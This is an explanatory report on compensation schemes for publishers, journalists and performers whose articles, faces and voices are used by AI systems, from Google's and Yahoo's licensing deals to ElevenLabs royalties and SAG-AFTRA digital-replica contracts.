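*Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026) describes another Cloudflare scheme, Pay Per Use, which pays for the uses that AI companies report. Payments could cover later uses of a stored page. The scheme also creates moral hazard, because the company that owes the money counts the uses.

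### Google's unexplained payments

Google is testing a scheme that pays for an article's contribution to an answer, but only if the contribution is significant and occurs while the model is writing. It pays nothing for an article that merely confirms a fact or that Google links to after the answer is complete.

This comes closer than a charge per fetch to paying for value, but it brings back the attribution problem. A log can record that the model received five articles, but not how much worse the answer would have been without the third. Google has to make that judgement, and publishers can't check it. According to *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026), they see only a monthly amount, with no details of how Google calculated it.

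Rijo (2026), in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000*, describes Google's payments to publishers, which the news site The Information first reported. One early participant earns more than $1 million a year. A later one had received about $50,000 to $60,000 in total, and several smaller sites had received less than $1,000 over several months. For several small and midsize sites, the payments came to less than 0.1% of advertising revenue. Niche sites with loyal readers, such as those about anime and gaming, tended to earn more.

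These differences may reflect how useful the pages are. An anime site may have facts that Google can't find elsewhere, while hundreds of sites report the same football score. But nobody outside Google can tell whether the formula is fair or arbitrary, and the amounts vary from month to month without explanation. Several larger publishers have refused to join, hoping for a better offer. Small sites have less to gain from refusing, since Google can usually find another source.

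### Yahoo's collective licence

In November 2026, more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms launched the Internet Licensing Collective, a nonprofit that works much like a collecting society in music. Its first customer is Yahoo's AI search tool, Scout, according to *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026). Yahoo signs one contract and pays one fee for access to all the members' content.

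The fee is secret but depends on revenue, the collective's co-founder Doug Leeds said in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026). The collective divides the money according to how Scout uses each publisher's content and whether it credits the publisher. A page that Scout uses only to check a fact might earn less than detailed election results that it displays with a credit, according to Deck's (2026) Nieman Lab article, which quotes Guaglione's.

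A publisher's payment can be written as

payment = (fee − administration) × publisher's points ÷ all publishers' points.

In an example with invented numbers, Yahoo pays $1 million and the collective keeps $100,000 for its costs. A displayed article earns three points and a fact check earns one. All publishers together earn 90 million points, so each point is worth one cent of the remaining $900,000. A local newspaper with 20,000 displayed articles and 40,000 fact checks has 100,000 points and receives $1,000.

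If Scout answers twice as many questions but earns no more money, every publisher's points double, so each point is worth half a cent and the newspaper still receives $1,000. The licence is therefore a revenue share that the collective divides by use. Under a per-use royalty, the newspaper's income would have doubled. A revenue share suits a new product with many users but little income, because the developer does not owe a fee for every free answer, though the publishers bear more of the risk.

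The same risk applies to ProRata, another AI search company, which has promised publishers 50% of the revenue from its product Gist. That is a much higher percentage than most royalties, but in September 2026 Kelly knew of no publisher that had received any money from Gist.

The analytics firm Mather Economics estimates that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. The estimate comes from an economic model, not from rates that any company has agreed to pay. *RSL’s AI-use compensation plan for news* (Veseling, 2026) reports that John Boyden, who works for the collective, said in April 2026 that most publishers received "effectively zero".

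A collective can also spread the cost of an audit over its members. The RSL Collective, since renamed, promised its members that it would track use, bill AI companies and audit them. Yahoo still has the original logs, so an audit is useful only if the contract gives the collective access to them.

The collective's bargaining power is more doubtful. Members can leave after a month or sell their content separately, which makes it easy to join, but large publishers may take better offers and leave the collective with content that AI companies need less. The collective's first customer, Yahoo, was also one of the publishers it said it represented in April. A deal with a company that had no such connection would be stronger evidence that the model works.

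### Whether journalists get a share

The news deals pay publishers. In the United States, an employer usually owns the copyright in articles its staff write, so staff journalists have no automatic claim to the licence fee. They may benefit if the money pays for jobs or higher salaries, but the publisher can also keep it as profit. Freelancers who kept their copyright are in a stronger position, though many contracts transfer it to the publisher.

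A right to license does not ensure that creators are paid. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, points out that European licensing pays rights holders, who are not necessarily the authors. A compulsory scheme could have the same weakness unless the law reserved part of the money for creators.

Since 2019, French press publishers have had their own right to license online uses of their articles, and the law gives journalists an "appropriate and fair" share of the income. Publishers and staff representatives negotiate the percentage. At *Le Monde*, journalists receive 25%, and the newspaper has extended this arrangement to its AI deals, including one with OpenAI.

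If a newspaper with 500 journalists received €4 million a year from AI companies and divided 25% of it equally, each journalist would get €2,000. Nobody would need to find out whose articles the AI systems had used. As with Shutterstock's contributors, the amount each journalist received would rise with use only if the AI companies' payments did.

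## Faces and voices licensed by individual performers

Companies that sell digital replicas can count every use, but many pay the performer a flat fee. Others pay each time a customer uses a cloned voice or face. Under both arrangements, performers mostly negotiate alone, without the minimum rates a union contract would give them.

### Flat fees for avatars

An AI avatar is a video presenter that reads any script a customer types. To make one from a real person, the company films the performer showing a range of emotions in front of a green screen for about half a day. The performer typically receives up to a few thousand euros, according to *They sold their likeness to AI platforms*, a 2025 AFP report in The Star on people who came to regret such deals.

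Adam Coy, an actor and director in New York, licensed his face and voice to a company called MCM for one year for $1,000. A few months later, his partner's mother came across videos in which his avatar claimed to come from the future and predicted disasters. The contract allowed this because it ruled out only pornography, alcohol and tobacco. Coy still considered the deal "decent money for little work".

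The South Korean actor Simon Lee found his avatar on TikTok and Instagram posing as a surgeon or a gynaecologist. The avatar recommended lemon balm tea for weight loss and ice baths for acne. Lee called the videos a scam, but his contract prevented him from getting them taken down.

Connor Yeates, a British actor and model, was sleeping on a friend's sofa when Synthesia offered him €4,600 for three years' use of his likeness. Synthesia is a British company whose customers mostly make training and internal communications videos. Someone used Yeates's avatar to promote Ibrahim Traoré, who took power in Burkina Faso in a coup in 2022. Synthesia said its moderators had missed a few videos, partly because of a gap in how it enforced its rules on propaganda and polarising content. It has since introduced new procedures.

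Performers received less for TikTok's avatars. The New York Times reported in *He sold his likeness. Now his avatar is shilling supplements on TikTok* (2025) that Scott Jacqmein, an actor in Dallas, received $750 and a trip to California, while two other performers received $500 and a little under $1,000. Performers said the agency that filmed them had led them to expect royalties, but they receive none. TikTok lets advertisers use the avatars for free and earns its money from the advertising, so the avatars generate no separate revenue to share. A royalty would have to depend on the number of videos made or on what advertisers spend to promote the videos.

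Most of the performers interviewed also expected their avatars to stay on TikTok, but a clause about "third parties" apparently let other apps owned by TikTok's parent company, including the video editor CapCut, use them. Some advertisers broke TikTok's terms by running the avatar videos on other sites.

A talent agent told the newspaper that actors without representation often earn $300 to $1,000 for a commercial, and that represented actors can earn $2,500 or more on non-union jobs. TikTok therefore paid about what an actor would earn for one low-paid commercial, and the avatar it received could appear in any number of commercials.

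Journalists tend to find the performers with the worst stories, and nobody has surveyed how many performers regret their deals. Tracy Fetter, an artist and occasional comedian who also licensed her likeness to TikTok, finds it "kind of creepy" to see herself advertising a tree-cutting service, but she will probably renew. She had assumed someone would eventually animate her pictures without asking, so she thought any fee was better than nothing.

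### What a royalty would not fix

Suppose Jacqmein earned 1% of what advertisers spent on videos with his avatar. A $1,000 campaign for a product that embarrassed him would earn him $10. If the campaign lost him one $2,500 job, advertisers would have to spend $250,000 on such videos for his royalties to replace that fee. His royalty would rise as more people saw the video, but the harm depends on who sees it, because losing the interest of one casting director may hurt him more than the reactions of a million other viewers.

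Dan Dewhirst's Synthesia avatar appeared in Venezuelan propaganda. "I may have lost clients," he said, according to Futurism's *People will think I am involved in the coup*. He can't know, since clients rarely explain why they hired someone else.

One benefit of a royalty is that the company would have to record each use and could show the performer the record. Jacqmein hears about his avatar from friends and acquaintances, who text him once or twice a week. But even a complete log would reach him only after the video was public, and it would not include copies that advertisers had moved to other sites.

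A contract needs separate terms to give the performer control over how their likeness is used. It can ban certain subjects, require the performer's approval of each script, or let the performer withdraw. Script approval is the most protective, but small businesses like avatars because they can make a video in minutes, and waiting for approval removes much of that benefit. Alyssa Malchiodi, a lawyer who has represented performers in such deals, warns against clauses that grant worldwide, unlimited and irrevocable use with no right of withdrawal. A performer who agrees to such a clause and later becomes well known cannot buy back the right to refuse.

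### Synthesia's share options

Synthesia pays the actors behind its stock avatars, which any customer can use, a flat fee for three years. In March 2025, it also set aside company shares worth $1 million for some of these actors, according to *Synthesia launches talent experience program* by Voica (2025), its head of corporate affairs. Synthesia selects the recipients from actors whose avatars have been popular with customers or have featured in its marketing.

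The actors receive options, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. The options vest over up to four years, with the actor gaining the right to a further portion each month. If 50 actors divided the pool equally, each would have options on $20,000 of shares, and about $417 worth would vest each month over four years. If the set price were the share price on the day of the grant, an actor would gain $20,000 if the shares doubled and nothing if they stayed level or fell.

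The actor keeps the fee even if Synthesia fails, and also holds options that could pay off if it succeeds. The options are not a royalty, because their value depends on the performance of the whole company. An actor whose avatar appears in twice as many videos gains nothing extra unless Synthesia decides to grant more options. Shares in a private company are also hard to sell.

The $1 million pool is roughly 0.05% of Synthesia's $2.1 billion valuation, as reported in Caproasia's *UK Video AI Startup Synthesia Raised $180 Million at $2.1 Billion Valuation*. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had about 250 stock avatars and more than 65,000 customers.

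Synthesia's other terms probably matter more to someone in Yeates's position. Actors can opt out at any time, and Synthesia then deletes the avatar so customers cannot make new videos with it. Customers may not use stock avatars in paid social media ads, and broadcast use requires a separate release.

### Recordings bought for one purpose and cloned for another

Some performers never agreed to a replica. In 2019 and 2020, the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage took recording jobs through Fiverr, a website for freelance work. Their clients later turned out to be employees of Lovo, a start-up that sells synthetic voice-overs, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025). *Voice Actors Clear Early Legal Hurdle in AI Cloning Suit* (Kastner and Baxter, 2025) explains that the actors believed the jobs were limited recording projects, then discovered their voices in YouTube videos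 and podcasts. They sued Lovo on behalf of themselves and other voice actors.

In July 2025, Judge J. Paul Oetken of the federal court in Manhattan let the actors pursue claims against Lovo for breach of contract and for violating New York's right of publicity and state consumer protection law. He dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims. He did not find that Lovo had broken the law, because a judge at this stage assumes that the plaintiffs' account is true. According to Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025), copyright did not stop Lovo from selling new speech that imitated the actors' voices, but the actors could rewrite their claim that Lovo had infringed copyright by training on their recordings.

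The ruling helps performers whose contracts name a narrow purpose, since a buyer who goes beyond it may be liable for both breaching the contract and cloning the voice. Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, calls the case a reminder of the hazards of not contracting properly with people you don't employ. A company can avoid most of this risk by asking for the right to clone a voice in writing, and an actor who needs the job may well sign.

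Lehrman and Sage may get little from their case. Lovo filed for bankruptcy, and Oetken paused the lawsuit on May 28, 2026, shortly before a hearing on another motion to dismiss. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo listed assets of $245,224 and liabilities of $17,788, a difference of about $227,000. Lovo had advertised that it built its software from thousands of voices. If 1,000 actors won and shared the $227,000, each would receive about $227 before legal costs.

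### ElevenLabs' payments per character

ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic speech, runs a marketplace called the Voice Library that pays performers a royalty per use. A performer uploads at least 30 minutes of clear speech, preferably two hours or more, and passes a check that the voice is their own. ElevenLabs then makes a clone of the voice and lists it. When a paying customer generates speech with the clone, ElevenLabs credits the performer based on the number of characters of text.

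The default royalty was about $0.03 per 1,000 characters in August 2025, and voices with a quality badge or a rare accent could request up to $0.20, according to a guide by ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs' *How much do voice actors make?* gives a lower starting point of about 1.1 cents. An audiobook of 500,000 characters therefore earns the performer $15 at the usual default:

500,000 ÷ 1,000 × $0.03 = $15.

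| Royalty per 1,000 characters | Ten-minute script (9,000 characters) | Audiobook (500,000 characters) | Audiobooks needed to earn $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.011 | $0.10 | $5.50 | 182 |
| $0.03 | $0.27 | $15 | 67 |
| $0.20 | $1.80 | $100 | 10 |

At the $0.03 rate, customers would have to make 67 audiobooks with a performer's voice for the performer to earn what Coy received for one year's use of his avatar. A human narrator would earn far more per book, about $2,300. The audiobook would last a little over nine hours, at ten minutes per 9,000 characters, and ElevenLabs puts average pay for recording audiobooks at $250 an hour.

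The comparison is a little unfair because the performer does no further work after making the clone, and many of these books would not have had a human narrator anyway. One author's father told the company that conventional production would have cost his family more than $3,000 per title. With a marketplace voice, an author can produce an audiobook for less than $100, according to ElevenLabs. For a 500,000-character book at the default rate, the performer receives at least 15% of what the author pays. That share is within the range Shutterstock pays on ordinary downloads, so the royalty is tiny mainly because synthetic speech is cheap.

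Performers choose a price within limits that ElevenLabs sets. The company offers many similar voices, and customers can upload a recording to find voices that resemble it, so a narrator who asks for $0.20 can lose a customer to one who charges $0.03.

The default rate depends on the notice period, the time the voice stays available after the performer decides to withdraw it. This can range from zero to two years, according to ElevenLabs' *Payouts*. Performers who want a better default rate may therefore have to give up some of the control that Lee lacked. They can at least have ElevenLabs block sensitive kinds of content.

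In June 2026, ElevenLabs required performers to have an active paid subscription to receive their money, but by December it had dropped this requirement. Its current rules do not give the default rate in cents.

### Who holds the records

Performers can track their usage on a dashboard, but ElevenLabs runs it, counts the characters and decides which ones were paid for. Speech generated by customers on free accounts earns no royalty, so the amount owed is hard to check even for someone who knows the total number of characters.

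The blog RoboRhythms reported in *ElevenLabs voice cloning rewards are shrinking* that customers generated more than 600,000 characters on one day and the payment was $1.75, while similar use had earlier earned about $8. Average earnings per 1,000 characters fell from $0.021–$0.026 to about $0.009 in December 2025, although use had more than doubled. The blog does not identify the account holders, so the figures are weak evidence of a general decline. A growing share of free users could account for the drop without any cheating. A performer who sees only the payment and the total number of characters can't tell whether the drop came from more free users or from a mistake.

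ElevenLabs has also used flat fees. In August 2025 it offered selected actors guaranteed upfront payments for licences of one to 11 years, according to its *Turn your voice into passive income*. Their voices appeared in the default list that every user sees. A flat fee suits the company there because per-character royalties on its most visible voices could become expensive. It also gives ElevenLabs an incentive to steer customers towards those voices, although nobody has shown that it does.

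### What the total leaves out

By the middle of 2026, ElevenLabs had paid voice creators more than $22 million, twice the total six months earlier, and more than 10,400 people were earning money. That is a mean of about $2,100 each since the scheme began, but ElevenLabs does not publish a median or say how much of the money goes to the most popular voices.

The totals limit how many people can make a living from the marketplace. It paid out $11 million in six months, a rate of $22 million a year. ElevenLabs puts the annual income of a non-union voice actor at about $40,000. At most 550 people, or 5% of those earning, could have made that much from their clones, and only if everyone else made nothing.

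ElevenLabs publishes success stories that show what people can earn, though the company chose them and they may not be typical. The top earner was making about $4,000 a month in March 2024. Simon Patrick, an audiobook producer, earns a full-time living from a British male voice called Christopher. The actor Jessica Anne Bogart has earned more from clones of her voice than from the previous five years of acting.

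The total also excludes people who uploaded a voice and earned nothing, since the 10,400 figure counts only people with earnings. It does not subtract the cost of making a clone, which required a $22 monthly plan in 2025. It also does not count recording jobs lost because clients switched to synthetic speech, some of them lost by actors who never joined the marketplace.

### Faces that nobody orders

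Chinese platforms that license faces emerged in about May 2026 to supply AI-generated short dramas. Users upload photographs, set a price for each use and, on some platforms, say which roles they would accept, such as villains or romantic parts. When a producer selects a face, its owner has 24 hours to accept, according to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Users Find Little Money in ‘Selling’ Their Faces to AI* (2026). These terms give performers much more control than Coy or Jacqmein had.

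By late July, about 300 people had made their faces available on the platform ActID, but producers had used only roughly ten, according to PCWPlus' *Kínában már bárki bérbe adhatja az arcát AI-sorozatokhoz*. About 97% had therefore earned nothing. Producers paid 99 to 500 yuan (about $15 to $74) per episode. Platforms generally keep about 30%, so even at 500 yuan per episode, a performer would need around 20 episodes to earn $1,000.

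The platform was only a few months old, and demand could grow. But in October many users of several platforms still reported no income, and the head of AI production at a film company said producers mainly wanted celebrities and well-known influencers. A performer without a following bears the whole risk of a per-use contract, so a flat fee of a few hundred dollars may be the better deal if the contract limits what the buyer can do.

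### Recordings that improve a general model

Companies also pay actors for recordings they do not intend to turn into replicas. Between July and September 2023, during the Hollywood strikes, the emotion-analysis company Realeyes recruited actors for a study with Meta. Guo (2023) reported in *How Meta and AI companies recruited striking actors to train AI* that Realeyes paid $150 an hour for at least two hours. A 28-year-old actor identified as T. sat in front of three cameras and improvised responses to prompts such as "Share a sad story". The recordings were meant to help train Meta's virtual avatars and Realeyes' own software.

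The job advertisement promised that the companies would not use anyone's "individual likeness" for commercial purposes. The much broader data licence let Meta use the recordings and anything derived from them worldwide and in perpetuity, in media that do not yet exist, and share them with outside researchers. The Lowdown's *Actors Were Paid To Train AI As They Were Striking*, which reproduces Guo's article, quotes the one restriction, which was that Meta could not develop models that "generate your specific face or voice" in its products.

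T. accepted about $300 as a buyout of his contribution to general models but kept the right to sell a replica of himself. Meta could pay him a royalty on each order for an avatar of him, but it cannot easily measure how much his sad story improves thousands of other avatars. An hourly wage avoids this problem by paying for his time.

The wage was attractive to someone starting out, at a time when the daily union rate was roughly $200, according to Guo. But an hourly wage does not compensate actors for work they may lose later. Jessica, a background actor in New York, worried that companies could scan a few Asian performers and then create an Asian avatar that resembled none of them closely enough for them to sue. T. would be upset if the technology replaced actors, but he thought the companies would have found the data some other way if he had refused.

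A replica and a general model can be hard to tell apart. Google says that the presenters in its video tool are AI-generated, but that it used performances by professional performers to design their voices. When a customer selects one of these presenters, the choice is recorded under the synthetic presenter, not the people whose recordings shaped it. A contract could still require a royalty for those people each time a customer selects the presenter, if it listed them when the company designed the voice.

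Companies continue to buy such sessions. heise online's *Actors to train AI in emotions* describes how Handshake AI, which supplies human experts to AI developers, has begun recruiting performers. Some workers have accused the company of withholding payments. Contracts that pay by the hour are the simplest of these to check, but performers benefit only if they can collect the money.

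## Union contracts for digital replicas of performers

The actors who licensed their faces to TikTok or Synthesia had no minimum rate. SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, has negotiated minimum payments for digital replicas since late 2023, first in film and television and then in games and advertising. A company that signs one of these contracts cannot pay a performer less than the minimum, but the performer can ask for more. Most payments are multiples of "scale", the union's minimum rate for a type of work. A session fee is scale for one recording or filming session.

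Companies usually pay actors for their time, but a replica can produce a day's dialogue in minutes, so a wage for the time it runs would come to almost nothing. Depending on the union contract, companies instead pay for lines of dialogue, finished commercials or the days the performer would otherwise have worked.

### Dialogue by the line

In January 2024, SAG-AFTRA announced an agreement with Replica Studios, which made synthetic voices for video games. The actor receives a standard session fee for recording the material used to make the replica, according to GameSpot's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Full Terms Of AI Voice Agreement After Backlash From Members*. The fee at the time was $956.75 for a four-hour session. A game studio that licenses the replica pays one session fee for every 300 lines or 3,000 words of dialogue, with monster noises counted as words.

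An actor voicing a character with 1,200 lines would therefore earn 4 × $956.75 = $3,827, on top of the first session fee. If Replica builds the voice from old recordings, it must pay at least one session fee for them. The same minimum applies when an estate licenses a deceased actor's voice. Replica must also pay more to keep using the voice after an agreed period.

An actor who records 75 lines an hour needs four hours for 300 lines. At that speed, the game studio pays the actor as much for the replica as for a recording session. The studio can still save on recording costs and rewrite a line the night before release, but it has little reason to choose the replica just to pay the actor less.

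The actor earns a royalty on the dialogue that the studio generates, regardless of sales or how many players hear each line.

### The same lines at a marketplace rate

The union minimum for 300 lines is nearly 1,800 times what the performer would earn for them at the default royalty on ElevenLabs' voice marketplace. That royalty is $0.03 per 1,000 characters. At ten words a line, 300 lines come to roughly 18,000 characters, which would earn the performer about $0.54.

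Part of the gap comes from comparing two markets, union games and audiobooks. The 300 lines would last about 20 minutes, for which a human audiobook narrator would earn about $83 at the $250 an hour that ElevenLabs cites. Human actors in union games earn about 11 times as much as that for the same amount of speech. The rest of the gap, a factor of about 150, is the difference between a human narrator and a clone.

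The services also differ. A game studio wants a particular actor for a particular character and must get that actor's consent. If ElevenLabs charged $50 per 1,000 characters, most of its customers would choose another voice or give up on the audiobook. A union minimum raises the price of each order but does not guarantee any orders. The union actor is still better protected if no orders come, because the first session fee pays the actor for making the replica.

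### Speech generated during play

The union's main contract with the large game companies followed in July 2025. Members approved it with 95% of the vote, ending a strike of nearly a year, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *New SAG-AFTRA 2025 Interactive Media Agreement Approved by Members* (2025). The final text also ties payment for a voice replica to the number of lines generated, where a line is roughly ten words, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. Ordinary processing, such as noise reduction or a change of pitch, does not trigger a payment.

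Paying by the line, as for a script, doesn't work for a character that talks to players freely. If a million players each heard 100 newly generated lines, the Replica Studios rate would total about $319 million. SAG-AFTRA's contract with game companies sets the minimum for this "real-time generation" at 7.5 times scale, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract*. The contract raised minimum rates by 15.17% on ratification and by a further 3% each November. If those rises apply to the $956.75 fee, scale was about $1,170 by late 2026, and 7.5 times scale was about $8,770.

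That multiple does not rise with the amount of speech, so it works as a flat fee. It equals the price of 2,250 scripted lines at the Replica Studios rate, and a popular character could speak more lines than that within minutes of a game's release. The company takes the risk that players ignore the character, and the actor gives up any extra pay if the character is a success. An actor with a strong bargaining position can negotiate a higher fee.

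Game contracts have long relied on one-off payments. Performers receive no residuals when a game sells well, and a company that wants to reuse an ordinary recording in another game pays for the right once. The contract also adds a payment for each of the seventh to tenth sessions on a job, which rose from $275 to $285. An actor who records ten sessions receives an extra $1,140, regardless of sales.

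According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, the minimums do not cover replicas made from non-union recordings, or by prompting a generative AI system with the performer's name, unless the game generates the replica's speech live. Where no minimum applies, the company and performer negotiate the price freely. An actor who offers a game company an existing marketplace clone may therefore have no minimum for scripted lines, even if the company signed the union contract.

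### Commercials and the periods they run

Advertising already had a more elaborate system of repeat payments. Performers receive a session fee, followed by use fees that depend on where and for how long the commercial runs, and holding fees that keep it available. The 2025 commercials contract applies the same system to replicas. Members approved the contract with 96.9% of the vote (SAG-AFTRA, 2025).

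The contract defines a replica as a program that can generate performances the actor never gave. Under the final terms from SAG-AFTRA (2025), advertisers pay 1.5 session fees for each commercial in which a replica does something the actor would otherwise have done in person. They also owe the same use and holding fees as for a live performance, but can count one of the 1.5 session fees towards the use fees.

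Suppose the session fee is $800 and the commercial runs on streaming platforms for a year, for which the use fee is $10,000. An actor who performs in person receives $10,000 in total, because the advertiser can count the session fee towards the use fee. With a replica, the total is

1.5 × $800 + ($10,000 − $800) = $10,400,

before holding fees and benefit contributions. The replica costs the advertiser $400 more in fees, though it may save far more on travel and filming. If the replica only does work that fits into a session the actor has already been paid for, the advertiser owes nothing extra.

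The streaming fee is a flat $1,300 for four weeks, $3,000 for 13 weeks or $10,000 for a year, regardless of how many people watch. Commercials on national network programmes still earn a fee per broadcast, capped for each 13-week period, so this fee is a royalty up to the cap.

The advertiser can normally use the commercial for 24 months, after which it needs the performer's consent to continue. It must also destroy the replica when the last commercial's period of use ends, unless the performer agrees to let it keep the file, according to SAG-AFTRA's *2025 Commercials Contracts* (2025). These limits stop a series of flat fees from becoming a buyout and let an actor who has become better known ask for more money.

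Audio commercials can be personalised so cheaply that a separate fee for each version would make little sense. In an earlier waiver for AI-generated audio, SAG-AFTRA gives the example of a coffee commercial that greets listeners with "Good morning Duncan", "Good afternoon Duncan" and so on. The performer receives $550 for the commercial, $275 (half a session fee) for all the customised introductions together, and a use fee. The use fee for a year of unlimited digital use is $1,210, which brings the total to $2,035. The fee for four weeks is $385, or about $96 a week, compared with about $23 a week for the full year.

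The current waiver requires a company to pay one session fee for each commercial it makes with the replica, and the company can't count that fee towards payment for use, according to *2025 2028 AI Dynamic Audio Waiver Year Two* (2026) from the Joint Policy Committee, which negotiates for advertisers. The fee is the same if the replica comes from non-union recordings, which closes the gap that exists in games. Companies still pay extra for customised versions.

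### Days of work in film and television

The 2023 film and television contract, which ended that year's actors' strike, separates replicas by how the producer obtained them. An employment-based replica comes from work on a production, such as a scan on set. An independently created replica exists apart from any production, and its owner can license it for a film in which the performer never appears. A producer who uses an employment-based replica in the film it was made for pays the performer for the days they would have worked, as estimated in good faith. The producer cannot use the replica to avoid a week's employment, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Instagram Live Q & A on AI*.

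A day is a less exact unit than a line, because nobody can observe how long the actor would have taken to give the performance in person. If the producer estimates two days and the actor would have needed four, the actor loses half the pay. But paying by the day ties the pay for a film actor's replica to the wage for the job, and residuals follow as usual.

Until 2026, pay for independently created replicas was negotiable, but producers had to obtain consent and contribute to the union's benefit funds. Under the 2026 contract, the minimum pay is the rate for an actor hired by the day. The performer also receives residuals if a human in the role would have earned them, according to the Association of Talent Agents. These terms matter most to performers who own a replica but have little bargaining power.

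The same contract extends the protection for employment-based replicas to those made from ordinary footage, so a studio cannot avoid the rules by skipping the scan. Producers will also need consent to use a replica to dub an actor into another language, which they could previously do without asking. The dubbing change applies to films and programmes that begin filming from July 2027.

| Contract | What the company pays for | Minimum payment | How it works |
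|---|---|---|---|
| Replica Studios (2024) | Each 300 lines or 3,000 words | $956.75, after a first session fee | Royalty on dialogue generated, regardless of sales |
| Games (2025), scripted speech | Lines of about ten words | Set in the contract for replicas of union work | Royalty on dialogue generated, regardless of sales |
| Games (2025), live speech | Permission to generate speech during play | 7.5 times scale | Flat fee |
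| Commercials (2025) | Each commercial, then where and how long it runs | 1.5 session fees plus use and holding fees | Minimum fee, flat fees for fixed periods and a capped royalty on network television |
| Film and television (2023), replica made on the job | Days the performer would have worked | Pay for those days | Minimum fee with residuals |
| Film and television (2026), replica made elsewhere | Use in a film or programme | One day's pay | Minimum fee with residuals |

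None of these minimum payments is a share of the company's revenue. Film actors come closest through their residuals.

### Synthetic performers and the "Tilly tax"

These minimums make replicas more expensive, so a company may prefer a synthetic performer, a character not based on a real person. Because a synthetic performer is not recognisable as any one identifiable person, as GALA's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* explains, no actor can claim a replica fee. In response, the union has secured a charge for using synthetic performers in advertising and a duty to negotiate over their use in film.

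If a commercial shows a synthetic performer alongside at least one human actor in a main role, the advertiser must pay 1.5 session fees, the same as for a replica. The advertiser also owes benefit contributions and, for some types of role, the use and holding fees that a human would have earned, according to Marcus, Isselin and Faro (2025) in *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs Transform in the Digital Age*. Marcus led the negotiations for the advertisers. SAG-AFTRA (2025) told members that the contract had removed the economic advantage of using synthetic performers.

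For commercials without any human actors, the advertiser and the union only negotiate over a contribution to the benefit plans, "if any". If the session fee is $800, a commercial with one human and three synthetic performers costs 3 × $1,200 = $3,600 for the synthetic ones, before use fees. If the advertiser replaces the last human as well, it may owe much less. The rule protects human actors in mixed casts but could encourage advertisers to use no human actors.

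Before the 2026 film negotiations, many people expected the union to demand a similar charge. A producer who used a synthetic performer would have paid into a compensation fund what a union member would have earned in the role. This became known as the "Tilly tax", after Tilly Norwood, a much-publicised AI-generated actress. Two studio sources told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*) that the studios would not consider it because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. Studios have generally resisted contract terms for technology without an established pattern of use.

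It is reasonable to object to setting a detailed price too early, since a fee based on a leading actor's pay would make little sense for a figure in the back row of a crowd. But the union has a good reason not to wait, because it would have less bargaining power once productions had learned to manage without its members.

The two sides agreed instead that studios do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value". To use one, a studio must notify the union and negotiate, and must show that the synthetic performer adds value beyond what a replica of a human would add. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said that sparing an actor from danger would therefore be a weak justification, because a replica could usually do the same stunt. The contract passed with 91.4% of the vote, according to Screen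 Daily (2026).

The contract does not define "significant additional value". An arbitrator may have to decide what it means, and can award damages above the wage that a human would have received. Crabtree-Ireland argues that studios will be deterred by this uncertainty and by the process, which he expects to take about a month. Ivy Kagen Bierman, a lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, sees an advantage in discussing real projects as the technology develops.

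Whether this deters studios more than the tax depends on how likely they are to lose. If a role would have paid a human $10,000, the tax would have cost the studio the same amount. If the studio expects a 30% chance of losing in arbitration and damages of $25,000, its expected cost is $7,500, plus legal fees and any delay. Damages of $50,000 would raise that $7,500 to $15,000. A month's delay to a large production could cost more than either, but a studio that plans early may avoid it. The tax would have been easier to enforce, because nobody would have had to judge the artistic value of a synthetic performer.

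The film contract also distinguishes replicas from synthetic performers. A character voiced by a human does not count as synthetic, and the voice work remains union work. Producers who want to give a synthetic character an actor's recognisable eyes, nose, ears or mouth must negotiate with that actor. This rule probably would not cover a face blended from hundreds of actors. Jessica, a background actor, feared something close to this when she was recruited for the Meta study.

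### Who can refuse training

The commercials contract goes furthest in restricting training. Advertisers may not use performers' data to train AI without the union's consent, the first such restriction in a SAG-AFTRA contract. In effect, the union has refused on behalf of all its members. It has not set a price, so any payment would depend on a later deal.

Film actors have much less protection. Their contract, like the writers', only requires a studio to give notice and, on request, hold a discussion when it is paid to license their performances to an unaffiliated company for training a commercial generative AI system that the public can use. The studio doesn't have to agree to pay the actors any of the licensing fee. The clause does not apply when a studio trains its own internal model or licenses performances to a sister company.

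The union said in 2023 that it could not obtain a consent requirement while courts were still considering whether training needed permission, and that no other Hollywood guild had obtained one. American labour law also limits what the union can insist on. Companies must bargain over wages, hours and working conditions but can refuse to discuss other subjects, and it is unclear whether they must bargain over some uses of AI. The studios have a strong legal position because they own the recordings. The union won payment for replicas in bargaining, as an exception to that ownership.

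Measuring one actor's contribution to a general model is difficult, which helps explain why actors receive no individual royalty. It is a weaker explanation for why they receive no payment at all, because the studio knows what it received for the licence and could pay a fixed percentage into a fund for actors.

### Consent, records and arbitration

A performer must sign or initial consent to a replica separately from the rest of the contract, after receiving a "reasonably specific description" of how the company will use it. Film and commercial producers generally must give 48 hours' notice. Under the commercials contract, an actor who first hears of the replica on the day of work and refuses can lose the job but still receives that day's pay. The description also limits later use, which could have helped the actor whose avatar posed as a surgeon. An advertiser needs explicit consent for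 anything that could offend a reasonable person.

Under these rules, actors know what they are agreeing to, but those who need the work may still have little choice. The union acknowledges that film producers can make a scan a condition of employment. It considers advance notice an improvement on the old practice of sending actors to a scanner without warning. The minimum fee probably protects newcomers more than the right to refuse does, because those who agree still receive the fee.

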